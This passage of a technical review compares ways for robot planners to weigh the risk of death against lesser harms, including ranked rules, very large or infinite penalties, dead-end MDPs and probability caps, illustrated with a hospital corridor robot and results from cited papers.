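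Halder and colleagues tested their planner against the preemptive scheme on 1,750 simulated traffic scenarios with 12 ranked rules. Their planner took 0.38 seconds per plan on average, compared with 4.9 seconds for the preemptive scheme. The preemptive scheme found no feasible plan in 51.3 percent of the scenarios. In the rest, the two methods produced plans of nearly the same quality.

The failures come from the implementation. In principle, the plan from one level always satisfies the constraints on the next, so a feasible plan always exists. But the implementation enforced the frozen values by discarding every random trajectory that violated one, and with many levels few trajectories survived. A different solver might do better. The computation time of 0.38 seconds is also longer than the 0.2 seconds between plans, so the method would need to be about twice as fast to keep up with a real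 car.

In these scenarios the collision rule had only two values, collision or no collision. If every trajectory the planner generates ends in a collision, they all tie on that rule, and the planner selects which collision the car has using the next rule, making room for ambulances. Censi and colleagues avoid this by measuring the energy of the impact, and Halder and colleagues note that a designer could give the collision rule more intervals.

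### Weights that shrink during the search

It is also possible to keep the exact costs in one weighted sum and reduce the weights of the lower levels as the computation proceeds. Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues (2024), in *Lexicographic Descent*, a paper they revised in 2026, minimise

F = r₀ + w₁(k) × r₁ + w₂(k) × r₂ + …

where r₀ is the violation of the top rule, r₁ that of the next, and k counts the steps of the computation. All the weights shrink towards zero, and each shrinks faster than the one above it.

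F ranks any two plans correctly from some step onward, but that step varies from pair to pair, so no fixed set of weights ranks all pairs correctly. In the corridor, a weighted sum ranks WAIT ahead of PASS SLOWLY only if a death counts for more than about 90 billion points. If the difference in risk were a thousand times smaller, a death would have to count for a thousand times more, and the difference can be arbitrarily small.

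Starting with extreme weights makes the sum ill-conditioned, meaning that it is far steeper in some directions than in others. Steps small enough for the steep directions make almost no progress in the shallow ones. The optimiser also commits early, as in the preemptive scheme, because the lower rules have too little weight to guide it. Penlington and colleagues therefore begin with weights of similar size and change them gradually.

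They illustrate the effect with two rules on a square:

r₀ = (x₂² − 1)²

r₁ = (x₁ − 1)² + (x₂ − 2)²

The top rule's violation is zero along two lines, x₂ = 1 and x₂ = −1, and rises between them. The best point overall is (1, 1), where r₁ is 1. The best point on the line x₂ = −1 is (1, −1), where r₁ is 9. Penlington and colleagues started the method from 10,000 random points, with three schedules for w₁.

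| w₁ at step k | Starting points from which it reached the best point |
|---|---|
| 1/1.1ᵏ | 2.5% |
| 1/(1 + 0.1k) | 73.5% |
| 1/(k + 1)^¼ | 100% |

While w₁ is above about 0.3, the sum has a single low point, in the upper valley, so a run that starts in the lower valley can still cross the ridge. Under the fastest schedule, w₁ drops below 0.3 after 13 steps and soon becomes too small to move the run even along its own valley. Under the slowest schedule, w₁ stays above 0.3 for about 121 steps, which was long enough for every run to cross. But the slowest schedule ranks the rules only weakly, since the lower-ranked rule still has about 3 percent of the top rule's weight after a million steps.

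The slowest schedule succeeds in this example, but Penlington and colleagues leave open which schedules reach the best point in other problems. In general, they prove only that the method approaches points where small changes no longer improve the top rule, a guarantee the preemptive scheme also offers.

They also tested the method on recorded Waymo traffic, in a simulator where the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements and do not react. The car had five rules, in order of priority: avoid collisions, stay on the correct carriageway, keep to the speed limit, arrive on time and keep to the lane. The new method and the preemptive scheme tied in 117 of 150 ordinary scenarios, counting differences of up to 0.001 on a rule as equal. The preemptive scheme had larger average violations on all five rules, mainly because of a few scenarios. In two of these, it committed to a plan in which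 the car left the road and stopped, and the lower levels could not undo this.

A harder test had 15 variants of a scene in which another vehicle cuts in front of the car and brakes to join a traffic jam. The car can stop behind it or move into the free lane on the left. Changing lanes ranks higher because arriving on time takes priority over keeping to the lane. With the preemptive scheme, the car stayed behind the other vehicle in all 15 variants. With the new method, it changed lanes in 14 and had the better-ranked result in 13. In one of the two failures, the car exceeded the speed limit by 1.15 metres per second for 0.2 seconds. In the other, the vehicle cutting in pushed it onto the shoulder.

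The new method also had a worse average score on the collision rule in these variants, 0.0038 compared with 0.000056. The rule includes keeping a safe clearance, so a score above zero doesn't necessarily mean a crash, and one bad variant could account for most of the difference. But the weights may also have contributed. The schedule was so slow that after the 480 steps used for each plan, the collision rule had only about 2.2 times the weight of the carriageway rule and 22 times the weight of the lane rule. The ranking holds in the limit, but a car has to act well before the weights reach that limit, while they still allow trade-offs.

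In theory, infinitesimal weights remove the need for a limit. If α is an infinite number, the weights 1, 1/α and 1/α² respect the ranking for every pair of plans, because no finite multiple of 1/α reaches 1. *A Non-Archimedean Interior Point Method for Solving Lexicographic Multi-Objective Quadratic Programming Problems* (2021) proves that every ranked problem is equivalent to a problem with one cost of this kind, and presents a solver for quadratic costs. *Linear lexicographic optimization and preferential bidding system* (2022) describes a similar solver for linear costs. The computer has to store each number as a list of ordinary and infinitesimal parts and use the whole list in every calculation. According to Penlington and colleagues, computing effort and numerical instability have so far limited the use of such methods.

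### Rounding the risk of death

Most of these planners score a trajectory as if the robot knew what would happen. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks*, extends rulebooks to uncertain outcomes, so that a rule can score a plan by its probability of death. Each rule has a risk measure, which can be the expected violation, the worst case or the average over the worst few percent of outcomes. Each rule also has a threshold γ, and the ranking compares only the excess

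e = max(0, risk − γ)

All plans at or below the threshold count as equal, so the robot can choose among them using the lower levels. If no plan meets the threshold, the robot takes the one that exceeds it by the least, whereas a strict risk cap would leave it with no plan.

With a threshold of 10⁻⁸ on the probability of death, WAIT and PASS SLOWLY both have an excess of zero, and PASS FAST has an excess of 4 × 10⁻⁸. The robot passes slowly because that has a lower graded cost than waiting. With a threshold of 10⁻⁹, PASS SLOWLY has a small excess, so the robot waits.

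Wongpiromsarn's algorithm also moves on to the next level without solving the current one exactly. It divides the space of plans into boxes and calculates the lowest risk possible in each box from a known limit on how fast the risk can change. It discards the boxes that cannot contain the best plan and splits the others. When the computing time for a level runs out, it keeps every plan that might still be the best and continues with the next level. At the end, it reports how far from the optimum the chosen plan could be on each level.

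A designer who does not want to rely on a single threshold can sort the probability of death into classes by powers of ten, following Halder and colleagues. Class 0 might contain risks below 10⁻⁹, class 1 risks from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸, and class 2 risks from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷, with each upper limit belonging to the next class. The designer then rounds the graded cost down to whole points and gives it four binary digits, enough for 0 to 15. The score is 16 × class + points.

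| Plan | Risk class | Points | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAIT | 1 | 10 | 26 |
| PASS SLOWLY | 1 | 1 | 17 |
| PASS FAST | 2 | 0 | 32 |

The robot now passes slowly. The rounding removes the difference of one death in ten billion encounters but keeps the much larger difference between passing slowly and passing fast. Many people will consider this the sensible choice, and the robot reaches it without assigning a finite penalty to a death.

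Within a class, however, a higher risk of death carries no penalty. To reduce distress by one point, the robot would accept an increase in the risk of death per encounter from 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ to 9.9 × 10⁻⁹. For a hospital group with 10,000 encounters a day, that is one additional death about every 31 years. The designer has decided which differences in the risk of death to ignore, even without setting an exchange rate between death and distress.

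The choice also depends on where the classes begin. WAIT has a risk of 1.0 × 10⁻⁹, which is on a class boundary. Halder and colleagues use intervals that include their upper end instead of their lower end. Under that convention, WAIT moves to class 0, its score falls from 26 to 10, and the robot waits. A designer could move the boundary away from these two plans, but with other patients and corridors, some pairs of nearly equal risks will fall on opposite sides of the new boundary.

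## Giving death an infinite or very large penalty

A designer who rounds the risk of death has to decide which differences in risk to ignore. An infinite penalty seems to avoid that decision. If M is infinite in the formula G + M × p, no saving in distress or delay can make up for a death. Other designers use a very large finite penalty to get the same effect, and several theorems state conditions under which this works.

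### Infinity times a small probability

The infinite penalty adds nothing to a plan with no risk of death. It makes the expected cost of every other plan infinite, however small the risk is. In the corridor:

WAIT: 10.02 + ∞ × 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ = ∞

PASS SLOWLY: 1.01 + ∞ × 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ = ∞

PASS FAST: 0.20 + ∞ × 5 × 10⁻⁸ = ∞

The three plans tie. A planner that breaks ties by taking the last plan on its list would pass fast, which is 50 times as likely to kill the patient as waiting. Benavoli and colleagues objected that an infinite bonus for obedience hides the difference between doing a task well and doing it badly. In the corridor, the infinite penalty also hides differences in the risk of death, which the designer wanted the robot to weigh most heavily.

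An infinite penalty does work when some plan carries no risk. The robot then rejects every risky plan and chooses the lowest-cost plan among the rest, as in LaValle's trick for discarding plans that miss the goal. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues) describes an absolute ban on failure as a limiting case of a constrained MDP, in which the budget for failures is zero or the cost of a failure is infinite. The two descriptions agree as long as the robot can reduce the probability of failure to zero. In the corridor, a budget of zero rules out all three plans, while an infinite cost leaves the robot unable to rank them.

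### Planning with dead ends

Planning researchers ran into the same difficulty with tasks in which a robot has to reach a goal at the lowest expected cost. The standard theory assumes that some policy reaches the goal with certainty from every state. This excludes dead ends, states from which the robot can no longer reach the goal, such as the bottom of a staircase it has fallen down. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, by Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, extends the theory to three kinds of problem that contain them.

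In the easiest kind of problem, dead ends exist, but the robot can avoid them with certainty from its known starting point. An infinite cost is then harmless in principle, but value iteration, the most common algorithm, fails. It repeatedly recalculates the cost of every state from the costs of the states that follow it, and it stops when the costs settle. The cost of a dead end never settles, because it grows with every pass. A search that begins at the starting point and follows only the policy with the lowest current cost estimate can still stop, because dead ends drop out of that policy as their costs grow.

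When the robot cannot be sure of avoiding dead ends, the designer can give them a finite penalty D. Kolobov and colleagues give the example of someone who remembers only on the day that they have an expensive ticket for a concert in another city. A private jet would almost certainly get them there in time, but a regular flight with a connection is so much cheaper that a rational person would risk missing the concert and losing the price of the ticket.

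Charging D on arrival at a dead end can produce an odd ranking, however. Suppose D is 100 and the only action in some state costs 1.01 and leads to a dead end with probability 0.99 and to the goal with probability 0.01. The expected cost of that state is 1.01 + 99 = 100.01. A state with a little hope left therefore counts as worse than a state with none, and Kolobov and colleagues show that a larger D does not remove the paradox, since the action's cost can be larger too. They let the robot give up at any point and pay D, which caps the cost of every state:

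J(s) = min{ D, min over a of [ c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × J(s′) ] }

Here J(s) is the lowest expected cost from state s, and the sum runs over the states s′ that can follow. Giving up makes sense when the goal is to reach a concert, but if D is the penalty for a death, the cap means that a perfectly safe route with an expected cost above D counts as no better than killing someone. The designer must therefore set D above the expected cost of every safe route the robot should take.

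Kolobov and colleagues illustrate dead ends that have an infinite penalty with a team of climbers planning an ascent of Mount Everest. Every policy has some chance of a fatal accident, so every policy has an infinite expected cost. They therefore replace expected cost with a two-step criterion.

1. Find the highest probability of reaching the goal from each state. Call it P*(s). It is 1 at the goal, and elsewhere P*(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × P*(s′).
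2. Keep only the actions that attain this maximum. Among the policies built from them, choose the one with the lowest expected cost over the runs that reach the goal.

To carry out the second step, they remove the dead ends and change the transition probabilities of the remaining actions to

P(s′ | s, a) × P*(s′) / P*(s)

This is the probability of moving to s′ given that the run will end at the goal. Suppose an action leads with probability 0.9 to a state where success is certain and with probability 0.1 to a state where the chance of success is one half. P*(s) is then 0.95, and the new probabilities are 0.9/0.95 = 0.947 and 0.05/0.95 = 0.053. In the changed problem the robot always has a way to the goal, so the standard algorithms work again.

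The repair turns the infinite penalty into a strict ranking that puts the probability of success first and cost second. To rule out killing with this ranking, a designer has to choose a goal that only a death can prevent. Any state from which the robot cannot reach the goal is a dead end, so if the goal is a completed delivery, a flat battery in the corridor counts as just as bad as a patient's death. If the goal is to reach the end of the shift with everyone alive, the robot in the corridor waits.

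### Counting the costs of failed runs

The second step leaves out any costs from runs that end at a dead end, which can matter when those costs are injuries. In a made-up example, a rescue robot can take either of two routes through a damaged building. On both routes, the building holds with probability 0.8 and the trapped person survives. With probability 0.2 it partly collapses, and the person then survives with probability 0.5. The chance of survival is 0.9 either way, but the routes differ in the injuries they cause to other people before the trapped person is saved or dies.

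| | Injury cost if the building holds | Injury cost if it partly collapses | Average over runs with survival | Average over all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 10 | 100 | 20 | 28 |
| Route B | 25 | 0 | 22.2 | 20 |

The criterion of Kolobov and colleagues selects route A because half of the injuries in a collapse happen in runs where the trapped person dies, and the criterion excludes those runs. The safety model of Shakerinava and colleagues would also select route A, since it too counts value only in futures where nobody dies.

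Trevizan, Teichteil-Königsbuch and Thiébaux (2017), in *Efficient Solutions for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Dead Ends*, propose the min-cost-given-max-probability criterion, which still puts success strictly first but then minimises the expected cost of the whole policy, including runs that end in a dead end. It picks route B, which seems clearly better, because injuries matter just as much when the rescue fails. In their experiments, solving for this criterion was also up to ten times faster than the best existing approach. In the corridor, the correction makes no practical difference, because a run with a death occurs at most once in 20 million encounters.

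### When a finite penalty gives the same policy

Minimising one number with a large finite penalty is faster than solving a problem in two steps. Kolobov and colleagues state a theorem that, for any given problem, there is a threshold above which every finite penalty leads to the same policies as the infinite one.

They illustrate what goes wrong below the threshold with a robot that has two actions. The risky action costs 1 and leads to a dead end half of the time, while the safe action costs 3 and always reaches the goal. With a penalty of 4 for the dead end, the risky action has an expected cost of 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, so the robot is indifferent between the two. It takes the risky action if the penalty is smaller and the safe one if it is larger.

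A threshold exists because a problem with finitely many states and actions has finitely many deterministic policies. Some pair of these has the smallest nonzero difference in the probability of success, and a large enough penalty makes even that difference outweigh any saving in cost. The theorem needs one correction, because a growing finite penalty approaches the criterion of Trevizan and colleagues, not the two-step criterion of Kolobov and colleagues. A finite penalty adds 0.1 × M to the expected cost of both rescue routes and counts the injuries in all runs, so it favours route B however large M is, whereas the two-step criterion favours route A.

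Kolobov and colleagues know of no principled way to choose the penalty in advance but found it easy to guess. They tested 21 planning-competition problems, most with unavoidable dead ends, and a penalty of 500 gave the right policy in every one. The search with this penalty was at least ten times as fast as the two-step method. Raising the penalty to 500 million changed the running time by a factor of at most 1.5, because the software recognised most dead ends immediately and gave them their full cost. Without this detection, the search has to raise the cost of a dead end gradually to the penalty, and running times grew by orders of magnitude.

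These results are encouraging for anyone who wants to use ordinary planning software, but they come from puzzles in which one policy is noticeably more likely to succeed than another. A robot needs a larger penalty when the differences in risk between policies are smaller, and near a frail patient those differences can be tiny.

### Exact penalties and soft constraints

Engineers who optimise trajectories have their own argument for finite penalties. Suppose the robot has to minimise a cost f(x) subject to the constraint g(x) ≤ 0. An exact penalty function moves the constraint into the cost:

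f(x) + M × max(0, g(x))

The penalty is exact if, for some finite M, the plan that minimizes the penalized cost is also the best plan under the constraint. For convex problems, where every local optimum is also global, this usually holds once M exceeds the constraint's shadow price, the rate at which the best achievable cost falls as the constraint loosens.

For example, suppose a robot must stay at least 1 metre from a person, and each metre of distance adds 100 points of detour. The shadow price of the constraint is then 100 points per metre. If the penalty M is 90 points per metre of violation, moving closer saves more in detour than it adds in penalties, so the robot goes as close as it can. If M is 110 or more, the robot stays exactly 1 metre away.

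Many designers square the violation because a squared penalty changes smoothly and is easier to optimise. But the penalty for a very small violation is then almost zero, so the robot always violates the constraint a little. In the example it minimises

100x + M × (1 − x)²

and passes 50/M metres too close. That is 5 centimetres with M = 1,000 and 0.05 millimetres with M = 1,000,000. The error shrinks but never disappears.

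Predictive control, in which the robot replans a short stretch of its movement several times a second, uses the same idea under the name of soft constraints. Du and colleagues softened collision avoidance in this way so that sensor noise would not leave their robot without a plan. In general, the designer allows a violation s and charges for it:

minimise f(x) + M × s subject to g(x) ≤ s and s ≥ 0

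A plan now always exists. If M is large enough, the robot obeys the constraint whenever it can and otherwise violates it as little as possible.

A designer can soften a ban on killing in the same way. The constraint p ≤ 0, which no plan in the corridor meets, becomes p ≤ s with a penalty of M × s. The smallest s allowed is p, so the robot minimises G + M × p, which is the ordinary penalty formula. The ban's shadow price is the number of points the robot could save per unit of extra death probability. A constraint on distance may have a shadow price of a hundred points per metre, but the shadow price of a death can reach billions of points, because an increase in p far too small to measure can spare someone noticeable distress.

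### Harm that comes after the point of no return

A robot may do something that makes a death unavoidable several seconds before it happens. If the robot discounts future costs, this delay shrinks the penalty, so the designer has to make the penalty larger to compensate. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, work out how much larger it must be in reinforcement learning, where a machine learns a policy by trial and error. In their example, a car heading towards a pedestrian has not yet hit anyone but is too close and too fast to stop in time. They call such a state irrecoverable and assume that a safety violation follows within H steps of entering one.

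Their model is deterministic, so each action has exactly one result. The discount factor is γ, and each reward lies between r_min and r_max until the robot reaches an unsafe state. The robot then stays there and receives a reward of −C at every later step. Deriving the bound on C takes three lines.

1. At best, a robot that takes an unsafe action earns r_max for H steps and −C forever after. The discounted total is [r_max × (1 − γᴴ) − C × γᴴ] / (1 − γ).
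2. At worst, a robot that stays safe earns r_min forever, which adds up to r_min / (1 − γ).
3. The safe total is larger whenever C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max.

With any C above this bound, an optimal policy always takes a safe action if one exists. Thomas and colleagues charge C at every step, so the equivalent single charge at the moment of the violation is C/(1 − γ). For rewards between 0 and 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and 20 steps a second, the bound gives:

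| Time from the point of no return to the harm | H | C must exceed | Equivalent single charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a second | 10 | 0.11 | 11 |
| 5 seconds | 100 | 1.7 | 173 |
| 50 seconds | 1,000 | 23,000 | 2.3 million |

The required penalty is surprisingly small for a car that brakes too late, but enormous for slow harms. If a patient dies an hour after the robot knocks them over, H is 72,000 and C would need more than 300 digits. A designer can avoid this by penalizing the collision itself, in proportion to the chance that the patient will later die of it, or by not discounting deaths, as Shakerinava and colleagues do.

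Thomas and colleagues tested the bound on four simulated robots that learned to run or hop. A violation was a fall or, for one robot, touching the ground with its head. Their algorithm learns a model of how the robot moves, simulates ten steps ahead from situations the robot has already been in, and recalculates C from the highest and lowest rewards seen so far. It earned at least as much reward as four algorithms that learn without such a model, with a fraction of the violations. When the researchers set C by hand, larger values led to fewer violations and slower learning.

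Thomas and colleagues prove safety for a robot that plans for the worst of the next states its model considers possible. The proof covers the finished optimal policy and assumes that these states always include the true one. In the experiments, they averaged over the possible states instead, because planning for the worst made the robot too cautious to explore, and the robots still fell during training. The experiments are good evidence that a penalty of roughly the right size reduces failures, but they do not test the guarantee.

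An appendix sketches an extension to actions with uncertain results. The robot should avoid every action whose risk of an eventual violation is p or more, and each such action must lead to a violation within H steps with a probability of at least q. The bound on C then has a denominator of

q × γᴴ − p

which has to be positive for the derivation to work. But Thomas and colleagues also note that q cannot be larger than p, and this makes the denominator negative. The extension could still work if there were a wide gap between the risks of acceptable and unacceptable actions. Without a gap, no penalty can make the robot reject an action just above the limit while it accepts a nearly identical one just below.

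### A finite penalty that makes every optimal policy safe

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves a more general result for deterministic systems. The viability kernel is the set of states from which the robot can avoid failure forever. Outside it, failure is certain, and the paper assumes that it comes within some maximum time T. There is then a finite threshold M* such that, for every penalty above M*, all optimal policies that start inside the kernel are safe and earn as much reward as the best policy under an outright ban on failure. A designer who is unsure of the threshold can therefore choose a higher penalty without making the optimal policy any worse, although very large penalties make that policy harder to compute.

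In continuous time, the threshold is

M* = (R × τ − V_low) × e^(T/τ) − R × τ

where R is the highest rate of reward outside the kernel, V_low is the lowest value of any state inside it under the ban, and τ is a time constant for discounting. A robot with a small τ is short-sighted. The threshold grows exponentially with T/τ, the time to failure measured against how far ahead the robot looks.

Massiani and colleagues illustrate the formula with a robot on a shelf. It loses 1 point per second while it drives, gains 1 point per second while it falls off the edge, and gets nothing once it reaches the safe end of the shelf. This reward deliberately favours falling, so only the penalty for hitting the floor keeps the robot on the shelf. For a shelf 1 metre long, a speed of 0.2 metres per second and a τ of 1 second, the penalty has to exceed about 4.4 points if the fall lasts 1 second, 295 if it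 lasts 5 seconds, and about 44,000 if it lasts 10 seconds.

They conclude that when one failure makes another unavoidable, the designer should penalise the earlier one. It is better to penalise the robot for leaving the shelf than for hitting the floor. A delivery robot could likewise be penalised once it is moving too fast to stop for a patient. This requires the designer to know where the point of no return is, which is often hard to work out.

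The size of the penalty needed depends on the other rewards as much as on the delay. In a simulation of a satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range, Massiani and colleagues compared several rewards for staying in the same orbit. With a reward of 1 for being exactly in the right orbit and 0 elsewhere, any penalty above zero was enough. When they rewarded the satellite for being at about the right height at any speed, the penalty had to be 111, because the satellite could also earn this reward on its way to a crash. When they instead subtracted reward for high speeds and thruster use, the penalty had to be 136. A designer who adds a bonus for prompt deliveries may therefore need to raise the penalty for a death.

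The theorem assumes that the robot has somewhere safe to stay. Massiani and colleagues expect it to extend to uncertain systems if the robot can still rule out failure whatever happens. If it can't, they recommend a limit on risk and expect penalties to give worse policies. For example, a robot can stay where it is and earn nothing, or leave, earn a reward and then fail. If the limit allows it to leave with a probability of at most 0.1, the best permitted policy is to leave with exactly that probability. The robot always leaves if the penalty is below 10 and never leaves if it is above 10. At exactly 10, it is indifferent between all probabilities of leaving, most of which break the limit, so no penalty reliably produces the best permitted policy.

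### The Minmax penalty

The safety theorems of Thomas and colleagues and Massiani and colleagues do not help when a robot always carries some risk. For such robots, *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2024) defines the Minmax penalty as the smallest penalty for unsafe states that leads to the lowest achievable probability of reaching one, whatever the other rewards are.

Written as a reward, a penalty that is large enough is

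(R_min − R_max) × D / C

where R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest rewards per step. D is the diameter, here a limit on the expected number of steps before the task ends, and C is the controllability, which measures how much the robot's choices affect its risk. (Neither letter has the meaning it had in the earlier formulas.) The formula is easy to understand as a comparison between two policies. Suppose R_min is at most zero and R_max at least zero. By taking more risk, a robot can gain at most (R_max − R_min) × D over the whole task. If C is the smallest nonzero difference in risk between any two policies, the riskier policy pays the penalty at least C more often. A penalty larger than the gain divided by C therefore makes the extra risk unprofitable.

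As the robot's control over the risk shrinks, C approaches zero and the penalty grows without bound. This happens because the penalty has to make the robot choose the safer policy however small the difference in risk, and a smaller difference requires a larger penalty per death. The result may seem backwards, since a robot that can hardly affect the risk has little reason to take it into account.

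The formula gives a sufficient penalty, but a smaller one is often enough. If the safest route to the goal is also the fastest, the robot needs no penalty. Nangue Tasse and colleagues give lower and upper bounds on the Minmax penalty rather than an exact value, and prove that estimating it accurately is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in all cases.

*An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) describes how a robot can estimate the penalty while it learns. The robot estimates the value of each state, which is the total reward it expects from there. It keeps track of the highest and lowest values it has estimated for any state and uses the difference as the penalty. The designer has nothing to tune and can combine the method with any reinforcement learning algorithm.

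Nangue Tasse and colleagues tried this in a grid world where the robot has to reach a goal without stepping in lava and sometimes slips. The robot took a short route past the lava when slips were rare and a longer one when they were common. Penalties that were too small led to unsafe behaviour, and penalties that were too large slowed learning. In Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks with obstacles, their robots learned safer policies than robots trained with constraints on expected cost, and still reached their goals when they could do so safely. They point out that work with constraints usually allows a cost of about 25 per run, so those methods were not designed for a limit of zero. The results show that a learned penalty can work well when collisions are common enough to learn from, but they are weak evidence about a hospital robot, whose training should never include a death.

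### Which penalty the corridor needs

In the corridor, the exact thresholds are easy to calculate. The penalty at which the robot switches between two plans is the difference in their graded costs divided by the difference in their probabilities of death:

PASS FAST to PASS SLOWLY: (1.01 − 0.20) / (5 × 10⁻⁸ − 1.1 × 10⁻⁹) ≈ 1.66 × 10⁷

PASS SLOWLY to WAIT: (10.02 − 1.01) / (1.1 × 10⁻⁹ − 1.0 × 10⁻⁹) ≈ 9.0 × 10¹⁰

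The total cost of each plan under four penalties is:

| Penalty for a death | WAIT | PASS SLOWLY | PASS FAST | The robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 10.02 | 1.01 | 0.25 | PASS FAST |
| 10⁸ | 10.12 | 1.12 | 5.20 | PASS SLOWLY |
| 10¹⁰ | 20.02 | 12.01 | 500.20 | PASS SLOWLY |
| 10¹¹ | 110.02 | 111.01 | 5,000.20 | WAIT |

In this example, even a penalty of a million points makes a death only 100 times as bad as an injury, and the robot still passes fast. Nav2's controller uses the same figure for collisions, though on its own scale. The robot waits only if a death counts at least as much as nine million injuries.

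The Minmax formula gives a penalty close to the higher threshold. The task has one step, the graded costs differ by at most 9.82 points, and the smallest difference in risk is 10⁻¹⁰, so a penalty of 9.8 × 10¹⁰ is enough. That is about 9 percent more than the robot needs. But the calculation assumes the designer knows about a difference of one death in ten billion encounters, which nobody could measure. If passing slowly were no more dangerous than waiting, no penalty would make the robot wait.

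The lower threshold is much less sensitive. Halving the estimated risk of passing slowly changes it by about 1 percent, because nearly all of the difference comes from the risk of passing fast. A designer who only wants to stop the robot from rushing past patients can choose a penalty of 10⁸ or 10⁹ and be fairly confident it will work. But no penalty is large enough to ensure the lowest possible risk of death in every corridor, and no fixed set of weights can ensure it either.

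Between the two thresholds, the robot passes slowly, as it did with rounded risks. The highest penalty in this range is about 5,400 times the lowest, so the designer does not have to be precise. A penalty also counts increases in risk within a class, which rounding ignores. With a penalty of 10¹⁰, a rise in risk from 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ to 9.9 × 10⁻⁹ adds 89 points, so the robot would not accept it to avoid one point of distress. But the designer has to accept that ten billion points of distress are as bad as a death, and needs a reason to choose that number over others in the range.

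## Capping the probability of death

A designer who cannot justify ten billion points as the cost of a death may find it easier to justify a probability. With a risk cap, the designer states the highest acceptable probability of death, δ, and the robot minimises the other harms within that limit:

minimise G subject to p ≤ δ

In the corridor, a cap of 10⁻⁸ excludes PASS FAST and allows the other two plans. PASS SLOWLY has the lower graded cost, so the robot passes slowly. It would make the same choice under any cap from 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ up to just below 5 × 10⁻⁸.

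Space agencies already state their requirements this way. *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration* (Ono, Pavone and colleagues, 2014) reports that ground operators for two Mars rovers decided whether to correct each spacecraft's course by checking whether the probability of a safe landing was above 91 percent for Spirit and 96 percent for Opportunity. According to a Tech Briefs summary of related work, a penalty "cannot explicitly bound the probability of mission failure", because the designer chooses the penalty and only afterwards finds out how much risk the robot takes.

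The planetary rover planner in *Risk-Aware Kinodynamic Motion Planning Under Uncertainty For Safe Navigation on Planetary Environments* (Kelkar, Dokania and Nakka, 2026) counts collision risk as a cost but does not cap it. In one scene, the final route had a risk score of 0.006 when both stages of the planner counted risk, and 0.29 when only the second stage did. The second stage could not move the route to the other side of the obstacles, and no constraint ruled out the riskier route.

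### From expected totals to probabilities

A constrained MDP limits the expected total of a second cost, whereas a chance constraint limits the probability of an event. Ono and colleagues use a joint chance constraint, which covers all N steps of a plan together:

Pr(the robot is in a safe state at every step from 1 to N) ≥ 1 − Δ

Standard planning algorithms add up costs over steps, but the probability of at least one failure is not the sum of the probabilities at each step. If a robot has a 10 percent chance of failing on each of two independent steps, the probability of at least one failure is 19 percent. Ono and colleagues therefore limit the expected number of failures, which is 0.2 in this example and is never smaller than the probability of at least one failure. This turns the problem into a constrained MDP and makes the limit conservative. The two quantities are equal when the failure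 is the death of a single patient, because it can happen at most once.

In a path-planning example, the loss from this approximation was small. With caps of 10, 1 and 0.1 percent, the robot failed in 8.05, 0.81 and 0.06 percent of 10,000 simulated runs. The last figure is only six failures. To check a cap of 10⁻⁸ this way, a designer would need about 300 million runs without a death.

### Why the cap cannot be zero

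A cap of zero would turn the constraint into an absolute ban. *Tight Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025), which plans for a car among human drivers, considers requiring the car to avoid every position another vehicle has a nonzero probability of occupying, but adopts a chance constraint instead. In many models of sensors and motion, an absolute ban has no solution because the errors follow a bell curve, which never reaches zero.

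Suppose a robot's position error towards a person has a standard deviation of 5 centimetres, and the robot touches the person if the error exceeds the planned distance between them. The table gives the distance it must keep under each cap. The middle column assumes the error follows a bell curve. The last column uses Cantelli's inequality, which limits the probability of an error of k or more standard deviations in one direction to 1/(1 + k²) for any error distribution.

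| Cap on the probability of contact | Distance if errors follow a bell curve | Distance that is enough for any error distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.4 cm | 15 cm |
| 1% | 11.6 cm | 50 cm |
| 10⁻⁸ | 28 cm | 500 m |
| 0 | none is enough | none is enough |

Real position errors may have a limit, since a robot cannot be in another building, but planning for the largest conceivable error may leave the robot no room to move. With a very small cap, the safety margin depends mostly on the assumed shape of the error distribution. The 28-centimetre margin is right only if errors still follow the bell curve 5.6 standard deviations from the average, where there are hardly any measurements.

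Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Safe Trajectory Generation for Manipulators Under Motion and Environmental Uncertainties*, use Cantelli's inequality for a robot arm that reaches between a construction worker's hands to tie together two vertical steel bars the worker is holding. The worker's arms sag as they tire, so their exact position is uncertain. Six times a second, the robot plans a movement and checks whether its next position keeps the probability of hitting the worker's arms below 10 percent. If not, it raises the cost of that movement and plans again.

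In simulation, the arm succeeded in 9 of 10 trials at each of three noise levels, and it failed when it missed the thin bars. It then tied the bars on a real construction-style setup. This shows that a robot can enforce a cap while it works, but a 10 percent limit on the chance of contact is very loose. *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (2026) uses a risk level of 1 percent in all its experiments. That is still a million times the corridor's cap, although most contacts with a robot are far less serious than a death.

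### The price implied by a cap

A cap seems to avoid the question of how much a death should count against other harms. But the usual way of solving the problem produces an answer. Ono and colleagues use a Lagrange multiplier, λ, to move the constraint into the cost:

E[cost] + λ × (E[failures] − Δ)

For a fixed λ, the term λ × Δ is constant, so the problem is an ordinary MDP with a penalty of λ for each failure. The algorithm solves this MDP, checks the risk of the resulting policy, and adjusts λ until the risk is just within the cap, which usually takes 10 to 30 rounds. The final λ is the penalty per failure that the cap implies, and it roughly equals the constraint's shadow price.

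The method was tested on a simulated Mars landing with real terrain data for a 2 km by 2 km area. The spacecraft can correct its course three times, with a random error after each correction, and fails if it lands on rocks or a steep slope. The cost is the distance the rover must then drive to visit a set number of scientific targets.

| Cap on failure | Risk of the chosen policy | Expected drive | λ |
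|---|---|---|---|
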